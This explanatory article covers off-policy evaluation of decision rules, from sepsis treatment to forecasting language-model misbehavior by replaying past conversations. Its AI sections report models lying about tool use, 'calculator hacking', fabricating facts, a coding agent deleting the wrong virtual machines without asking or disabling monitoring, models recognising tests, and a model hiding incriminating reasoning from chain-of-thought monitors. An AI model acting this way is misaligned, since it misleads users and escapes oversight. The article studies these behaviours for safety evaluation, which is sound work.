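$$\hat v(s_1) + \sum_{t}\Big(\prod_{k \le t}\rho_k\Big)\big[\,r_t + \hat v(s_{t+1}) - \hat q(s_t, a_t)\,\big]$$

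The bracket is the model's error at step t, with $\hat v = 0$ after death or discharge. As with a single decision, either the model or the dosing probabilities must be accurate, and the estimate still assumes no hidden information. When almost every record stops matching after a few steps, almost all later corrections have weight zero, so the estimate depends mostly on the model.

*Fitted Q evaluation* drops the weights and builds the predictions backward. The evaluator first fits a model of the outcome at the final step. For the step before, the evaluator adds any immediate outcome to the predicted value of the next state under the target rule, and fits a new model to that sum:

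$$\hat q(s, a) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \hat v(s') \mid s, a\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state. Repeating this back to the first step gives the value of the whole treatment.

Suppose 60% of patients in shock who get the rule's dose are stable at the next step and 40% are worse. With the rule's next dose, 90% of the stable patients and 50% of those who are worse survive. The estimated survival rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, even if no patient got the rule's dose both times. The method joins parts of different patients' records, so at each step it can use data from everyone who got the rule's dose at that step.

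Joining records this way is valid only if the state includes everything in the patient's past that affects the future. Suppose the rule's first dose contains so much fluid that it builds up in patients' lungs, and only 80% of those it stabilizes survive. The true survival rate is then 68%. If "stable" ignores earlier fluids, the evaluator mixes these patients with others who became stable on less fluid, and still gets 74%. The method also needs overlap for every state and dose that the rule would produce, and a model flexible enough to represent the values. An error in the estimate for a late step carries over into the estimates for all earlier steps.

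*State-distribution ratios* replace the product with a comparison of how common each state is. Let $d_t^\pi(s)$ be the share of patients who would be in state s at step t under the target rule, and $d_t^0(s)$ the share in the records. Then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\frac{d_t^\pi(s_t)}{d_t^0(s_t)}\;\rho_t\; r_t\right]$$

If 30% of patients would be in severe shock at step 20 under the rule, compared with 20% in the records, the ratio is 1.5. With a step weight of 2, a matching patient counts three times instead of a million times. To estimate the ratios, the evaluator starts at the first step, where the mix of patients is the same under the rule as in the records, and uses the observed transitions to predict the mix at each later step. This requires the same complete description of the state as fitted Q evaluation, and the log must contain every state the rule would lead to.

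These methods can disagree even in a simulator. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) evaluated a risky new rule for treating simulated sepsis patients. Assuming that patients would respond exactly as in the records, the median estimates were 0.546 from predicted values, 0.386 from ratio weighting, and 0.532 from a combination of the two. When the researchers allowed the probabilities of patients' responses to differ from the records by up to a factor of 4, the combined estimate fell to 0.338 in the worst case. With a factor of 2, ratio weighting gave a worst case of 0.534, higher than its estimate of 0.386 with no allowance. Allowing more possibilities can't improve the true worst case, so this increase must be estimation error.

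### Vasopressin timing, from records to a trial

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a prominent study known as OVISS, applied reinforcement learning to a simpler decision, which was when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

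The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Its score, estimated with self-normalized weighting, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. The score combines survival with blood pressure and other measurements, so this difference is not a direct measure of lives saved. In a separate analysis, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions agreed with the rule.

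The rule chooses between two actions instead of 25, so overlap should be better than for the AI Clinician, but close matches were still uncommon. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. At least 56% of the test patients never received the vasopressin that the rule recommended.

The link with survival lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, gave every part of the score equal weight, or discounted later outcomes more heavily. They calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain the result if it were associated with both agreement and death by a ratio of about 1.46. Closer monitoring could be such a factor, because attentive staff may both start vasopressin sooner and save more patients in other ways. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital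 mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

Another observational study, described in ICU Management & Practice (2025), had results consistent with OVISS. Patients who received vasopressin within six hours had 31% lower odds of death after statistical adjustment. But doctors chose the timing in both studies, so the two results could share a bias.

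*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomized trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes compared with starting it later. The trial does not directly refute the OVISS rule, which picks a time for each patient and might still help some of them. But the rule differed from normal practice mainly by giving vasopressin sooner and to many more people, so the trial makes the rule's estimated benefit considerably less believable.

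A randomized trial can also test the AI Clinician's general advice without using the program. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a trial protocol, randomly assigns patients to either limited fluids with early vasopressors or more fluids with vasopressors later if needed. A good result for limited fluids would support the program's general advice, but not the doses it recommends for individual patients.

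Researchers continue to learn sepsis treatment rules from past patient records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for steroid doses and checks it retrospectively on a second database. The OVISS team plans to use its model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. As of late 2026, however, no prospective trial of a learned sepsis treatment rule appears to have reported results, and nobody appears to have confirmed an offline estimate for such a rule in clinical use.

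## Language models replayed on past conversations

A developer can give a recorded conversation to a new language model and see what it writes, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. OpenAI replays conversations this way before releasing a new ChatGPT model, to forecast how often the model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

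### Writing the next reply again

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model, the grader, check each reply against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
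5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The new model is the target rule, and its action is a whole reply. Let x be the conversation so far, and let g(x, a) be 1 if the grader flags reply a and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of misbehavior is

$$r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, g(x, a)\Big]$$

This is the formula for V(π) with a grade in place of the outcome Y(a), which removes most of the difficulty of the bail studies. Nobody could find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, but a grader can score any reply, including one that the old model would never have written, so the method needs no overlap between the two models. Hidden information can't bias the result either, as long as the replay gives the model everything it would see in live use. The method also uses every conversation, whereas Yahoo's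 replay had to discard each visit where the new program picked a different story.

Replay forecasts what a model will write but not how users will react, so it covers only part of a release's effect on people. For example, if a model gives bad medical advice, the grader may flag it, but the replay can't show whether the user would have followed the advice, asked a second question or called a doctor.

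The forecast and the later check use the same graders, so they share the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

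The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violence. The other nine are forms of misalignment, meaning the model acts against what the developer or user intended, for example by claiming to have finished work it never did.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team reconstructed forecasts from older records.

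The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, including the worst forecast. "Calculator hacking" is when the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
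| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, but it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, whereas its real rate tripled.

OpenAI's usual tests use "challenging prompts," real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These exist for nine of the forbidden-content categories. Over the three releases, the real rate in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

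Three of the test prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those cases, replay's advantage is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for the prompts. But the extremism cases also show a weakness of fixed tests. Once every model passes, the test can't detect a rise like the one from 0.8 to 4.6 extremist replies per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

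The 1.5 cutoff depends on what happened after release, so a developer with a new forecast can't tell whether it belongs to the group where forecasts do well. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

### No better on average than assuming no change

A forecast of the new rate should at least beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers scored both forecasts by how surprising they made the real counts. If a forecast gives a rate p, and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

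$$L(p) = -\frac{K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

Lower scores are better. The replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that the replay is better overall (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The published rates lead to much the same conclusion. The median forecast from replay was off by a factor of about 1.5, and so was the median no-change forecast. The average score also depends heavily on a few common behaviors. If fabricated facts were left out, replay would have scored better than the no-change forecast.

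Williams and colleagues attribute the result to some bias in the replay and to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. That is plausible, and it suggests that developers should investigate when a replay predicts a large change, but that a small predicted change could easily come from the replay itself.

The comparison with rates estimated from challenging prompts was more favorable to the replay, which did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

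### Unfaithful replay and changed conversations

A forecast can miss because the test setup differs from the live service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 writes replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate in its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

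$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful replay}}$$

The developer can measure both factors, which nobody could do for the similar breakdown in New York.

Unfaithful replay caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Differences between the test setup and the live service must therefore have multiplied the error in the calculator-hacking forecast by at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since replaced that software.

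This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. The small effect of changed conversations also suggests that replaying a new model on conversations partly written by an old one did little harm. But these were successive versions of the same product, months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work for a new model with very different abilities, because people would bring it different tasks.

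For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions while they were in use. The researchers concluded that forecasts should probably use only the most recent conversations.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehavior has succeeded once, and only in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new kinds. If the search catches every kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for measuring any behavior at about 1 in 200,000 messages,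 so very rare failures need other methods.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Replayed conversations should give it few clues that it is being tested, since real people wrote the messages. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write replies in three settings and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each conversation was real or a test. Other monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

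| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The reasoning considers how graders or overseers will react | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The judge recognized conventional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

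The judge labeled real and replayed conversations as tests about equally often, so it couldn't tell them apart. This is strong evidence for ordinary chats, but it covers only the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A newer model would see earlier replies attributed to it that it would not have written, and it might notice. This matters because good behavior proves little when a model can tell it is being tested. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organization Apollo made the same point about its own results for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model.

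### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply is only text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, and each result affects its next step. Replaying the agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Without its tools, the agent would stop after its first action.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had several aids:

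- the original record, so that it could answer an identical command with the identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

A third model tested the simulator's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and picking the one it judged real. With a perfect simulation, it would pick wrongly half the time. It picked wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them.

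A convincing tool result can still be wrong. If the simulator generates a believable error message where the real command would have worked, the agent may do something it would never have done in reality. The original record also provides less evidence for the simulation the more the new agent's path differs from the old one's, so the problem of overlap returns in a milder form.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks produced rates of misaligned behavior close to the real ones, roughly within the margin of error. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the replay predicted higher rates in most categories.

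### Later forecasts and how they fared

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on safety tests, with each major model. The *GPT-5.5* card included estimates from replayed conversations. About three months later, in July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the replay method had changed too much to fairly compare those estimates with the real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

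The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare two replays, one of the new model and one of the old, on the same kind of conversations. If the replay inflates or deflates both models' rates by the same factor k, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{k\, r_{\text{new}}}{k\, r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall. Sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. The model would also misrepresent its work about 30% less often.

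These predictions are less reliable than they look. About one comparison in ten would meet OpenAI's threshold for a significant change by chance, and OpenAI didn't correct for multiple comparisons. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. A predicted change of 30% is smaller than the misalignment error, so it is believable only if the error affects both models equally. Calculator hacking shows that the error can affect models unequally, because a flaw in the replay of one tool matters more for a model that misuses that tool.

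The coding forecast is the one best supported by later evidence. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI later found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use. In one case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

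Some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using a near-final version of the new model, so this was not a clean test of forecasting from old records. The simulation was also easier to detect than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, now the judge, picked the simulated version as the real one 42% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, reports a test in which simulated users tried to provoke bad answers about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% under the previous model to 90.1%. Live experiments with real users showed no such decline. Both results may be correct, since the simulated users were far more difficult than ordinary ones.

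OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, puts the improvement in realistic work settings at a factor of only two to three, compared with a drop in misbehavior from 55.4% to zero in a staged temptation test. The replay is probably a better guide to everyday use than the staged test.

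Even the halving may be partly due to how the graders work. They rely heavily on the model's chain of thought to detect misalignment, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra behaves better and partly because its misbehavior is harder to detect.

### Replaying public conversations

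Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed three models on 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the public replay correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

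This result is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and it doesn't require special access to a model's reasoning. For the misalignment categories, hiding the chain of thought from the grader increased the average error only from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a slightly larger comparison in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. WildChat has few tasks involving agents or tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

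The same researchers used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes temptations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal which models are dangerous under pressure, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both scores mostly reflect general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty.

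### Why logged user ratings mislead

A grader can't determine whether users were satisfied. Many services collect user ratings, but people often choose which model to use, and their reasons for choosing it can affect their ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes short summaries, picks a model known for them, and rates it highly.

Suppose 100 readers like short summaries and 100 like detailed ones. Model A writes short summaries and model B writes longer ones.

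| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, among readers who like short summaries | 90% | 70% |
| Satisfied, among readers who like detail | 40% | 80% |
| Satisfied, if everyone used the model | 65% | 75% |
| Users in the log who like short summaries | 80 | 20 |
| Users in the log who like detail | 20 | 80 |
| Satisfied, according to the log | 80% | 78% |

Model A scores higher than model B in the log, but would score ten points lower if everyone had to use the same model. The readers' taste is hidden information of the kind that made bail records misleading. Replay alone doesn't help, because although the developer can have model B summarize every article, nobody has rated the new summaries. Even ratings of the same summary would come from the readers who chose the model that wrote it.

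Jin and Syrgkanis add a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating in that experiment of text m in context x. The value of model a in that context is then

$$q(x, a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x, a)}\big[r^*(x, m)\big]$$

The developer replays the model to see what it would write, and uses ratings from a randomized experiment to estimate how much people would like it. Random assignment ensures that readers' tastes are unrelated to the model they get. The estimate also requires that the model write in replay as it would in real use, that the experiment include texts like those the model would write, and that the model affect the rating only through its text. Averaging over all contexts also assumes that the experiment's contexts match those of the people the developer cares about.

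If a model took part in the experiment, its own randomized ratings already give an unbiased average. The replay adds precision, because a rating of one model's text is also evidence about another model that would write something similar.

The large log of ordinary ratings can then reduce random error. In a test on news summaries with 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, a method that pooled both lost 0.0128 points on a scale from 0 to 1 by sometimes recommending the wrong model. A method that used only the randomized ratings lost 0.0170. With 200 randomized ratings, the second method did slightly better, losing 0.0121 points while the pooled method lost 0.0128. The logs were artificial, built from a fixed set of summaries that a language model had scored, so the test compares the estimators but doesn't show how well they would do on real users' choices.

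The proof covers a single exchange. In a longer conversation, the reader's hidden preference affects their next message, which affects what the model writes. The preference then influences both the text and the rating, so the formula no longer holds.

### A learned world for the agent to act in

For long tasks, the evaluator needs to know how the world would respond to each action. Recorded tasks from another agent could in principle provide this information through importance weights, but the weights multiply at every step, as they did for sepsis. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights for agents whose actions are text spanned between 16 and 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the task.

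Their alternative, ADWM, learns a *world model* from the records, which is a model that predicts what an agent will see after each action. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it works like this:

1. The new agent reads the current page and chooses an action, such as a search or a click.
2. The world model predicts the next page in a compressed numerical form.
3. Another part of the system predicts the reward for that step and whether the task is over.
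4. The agent reads the predicted page and acts again, until the predicted end.

If $\hat r_t^{(m)}$ is the predicted reward at step t of simulated run m, the estimated value over M runs is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} \hat r_t^{(m)}$$

This is the many-step version of the direct estimator. It avoids enormous weights, but an error in one predicted page can mislead the agent and carry over into every later page.

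The researchers tested ADWM on four sets of tasks, including WebShop and multi-step question answering. To get agents of varied quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of existing agents' actions with random ones. They then ran each version in the real environment to find its true score. Across six comparisons, ADWM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. The best older method, self-normalized importance weighting, averaged 0.48, and ordinary importance weighting often ranked the agents in nearly reverse order.

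Five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, and three of the six correlations were not statistically significant. Distinguishing an agent from a copy that acts at random half the time is also much easier than choosing between two good agents, which is what a developer usually has to do.

ADWM also steers its predictions toward pages that would lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. This can distort the predicted world, because a real store doesn't change its pages to suit what a customer is likely to do next. The steering does improve the rankings. In a test with a single random seed, removing it lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. But the study measured only the rankings, and a method can rank agents correctly while giving all of them the wrong score. Liu and colleagues suggest using such estimates to reduce the number of candidates,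 and then running the best or most closely matched agents in the real environment.

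## Delegates more capable than the people who made the records

A *delegate* is a person, institution or AI system entrusted with decisions. The bail scores and dosing rules were used to choose among actions that people had been taking for years. A delegate far more capable than those people, with authority over a hospital network or an investment fund, would be valuable partly because it did things nobody had done before. Past records contain no outcomes for such actions, and they describe conditions before the delegate began making decisions.

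### Actions that nobody has tried

Suppose a delegate in charge of a hospital prescribes a combination of drugs that no doctor has used. Overlap fails, and the records would be the same whether the combination cures patients or kills them, so we cannot learn which from the records, whatever estimator we use. The problem grows as delegates become more capable. If a delegate mostly repeats what doctors do, we can estimate its value well from the log, but there is little to gain from using it.

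Replaying past cases, as OpenAI does with conversations, doesn't help here. A grader who reads a new prescription has to predict its effect on the patient, and that prediction has all the weaknesses of the direct estimator.

The opposite design keeps the delegate close to what people already do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes one such design, the *quantilizer*, proposed that year by Jessica Taylor of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under γ, and every other action gets probability zero.

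Let Q be the resulting distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that the utility estimate leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a \gamma(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is an importance weight, where the trusted distribution γ is the logging rule and the quantilizer Q is the target rule. The guarantee is that this weight never exceeds 1/q.

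Suppose human traders at a fund do something that crashes the market on one day in 100,000, at a cost to the public of $1 billion. Their expected hidden cost is $10,000 a day. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each of the 1% of actions that look most profitable 100 times as likely. In the worst case, every action that causes a crash is in that 1%, so the chance of a crash rises to one in 1,000 and the expected cost to $1 million a day. This bound is high, but it holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. A delegate that always takes the top-ranked action has no such bound, because if traders would choose that action once in a billion days, the delegate makes it a billion times as likely.

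The cap also makes evaluation easier, since a log of 100,000 human decisions contains about 1,000 from the best 1%. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's results, explains why nobody can improve on the guarantee. All the hidden harm might come from whichever action a rule favors most, so a rule that gives any action a weight above the cap has a worse bound. Among rules that stay within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

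The cap also limits how often a quantilizer takes good actions. If human researchers would find a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in 10 million. The table shows the trade-off when the estimated utilities of people's actions follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Largest possible multiple of the hidden cost | Average gain in estimated utility, in standard deviations |
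|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.37 |

Going from the best 10% to the best 1% raises the gain by about half and allows ten times the harm. Drawing N plans from the trusted distribution and taking the best involves a similar tradeoff. The harm from the chosen plan can't exceed the total harm from all N, so the expected harm is at most N times that of a single draw. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among N answers from a language model, proves that in a bell-curve setting even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, which is about 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000.

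The guarantee also requires the hidden harm from the trusted distribution to be small, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how to estimate that harm or choose an acceptable level of risk. *When to use quantilization* adds that the hidden effects must all be harms. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, these may have been offsetting large hidden harms. A quantilizer could then lose the benefits while keeping the harms, so only plain imitation would be safe.

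MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when decisions repeat. Caps multiply across dependent decisions, as the weights did for sepsis, so five decisions with a cap of 100 each allow a factor of 10 billion. To keep the factor for 20 decisions at 100, the delegate would have to choose from the best 79% of actions at each step, which is close to imitation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but only by assuming a form of independence between the harms.

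### Pessimism

Quantilizers ignore whatever the log shows about harm. *Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning* uses that evidence. "Offline" means that the algorithm learns from records without trying anything out. In one common form, it chooses the rule

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\big\{\hat V(\pi) - u(\pi)\big\}$$

where u(π) is an allowance for uncertainty that grows when the log contains few decisions like those π would make. Without it, choosing the highest estimate tends to select the luckiest error. If 100 rules are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of typically one point, the best-looking rule will seem about 2.5 points better than it is.

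The allowance makes the algorithm favor familiar actions unless the evidence for a new one is strong. This protects against unsupported optimism, but it also rules out a new cure until somebody tries it. Where the log has no data, the size of u depends entirely on assumptions.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, connect the two approaches by using the log to choose the cap. They start from a safe rule π₀ and an untested rule π, and limit the new rule's probabilities:

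$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

The mixed rule matches the safe rule when β is very small and the new rule when β is very large. The method raises β in steps, each time reweighting the safe rule's records to estimate how often the mixed rule would fail, and adding one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight. It stops before the estimate exceeds the failure rate the user will tolerate. This procedure accounts for the bias from picking the largest β that still looks safe, apart from an error term that depends on how much a single record can change the chosen β.

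In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecule design. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept that rate under control, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. These moderate limits still allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail, which is harmless when a failure only wastes a test.

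Giving a delegate authority over people requires a much lower tolerance for failure, and the imaginary failure means that certifying a lower rate takes many more cases. In the simplest version, with n logged cases, weights that average 1 and a cap of 100 on each weight, the imaginary failure adds about 100/(n + 100) to the estimated failure rate. Even a log without failures would need about 9,900 cases to certify a failure rate of 1%, and about 100 million to certify one in a million. Prinster and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds on average, not for each case, and requires a stable mix of cases.

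### Decisions that change the cases

A delegate with wide authority may change that mix. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The same idea applies to decision rules. Let D(π) be the distribution of cases, including the outcomes each action would bring, when rule π is in use. Let ℓ(z; π) be the loss from applying π to case z. The *performative risk* of π is its average loss in the world that its own use creates. Adapting a breakdown by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, we can write it as

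$$\mathrm{PR}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_0)}[\ell(z;\pi)]}_{\text{loss in the old world}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\pi)}[\ell(z;\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_0)}[\ell(z;\pi)]}_{\text{effect of changing the world}}$$

Off-policy evaluation estimates the loss a policy would incur under the conditions in which the records were made. It leaves out any change in loss that occurs because the policy alters those conditions. That change may be negligible if the policy decides only a few cases, but it may be large enough to reverse the evaluation's conclusion if the policy decides most of them.

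Suppose 3,000 drivers commute on two roads. Road A always takes 30 minutes. Road B takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, and 1,000 drivers use it, so it takes 20. A navigation service has 2,000 users, all on road A. The service estimates from its log that switching to B saves ten minutes. That is almost exactly right if ten users switch, but if all 2,000 do, road B takes 40 minutes and everyone is worse off. If the service then retrained on the new data, it would send them all back to A, and in the next round to B again.

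A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the cases that the stable rule itself produces:

$$\pi_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(z;\pi)]$$

Sending 1,000 of the service's users to road B is stable, because both roads then take 30 minutes and no driver can gain by switching. But the average trip took under 27 minutes before the service intervened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since data gathered under a stable rule give no reason to doubt it, even if a different rule would lead to better outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the world responds weakly enough to model changes and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, but it may never settle if these conditions don't hold.

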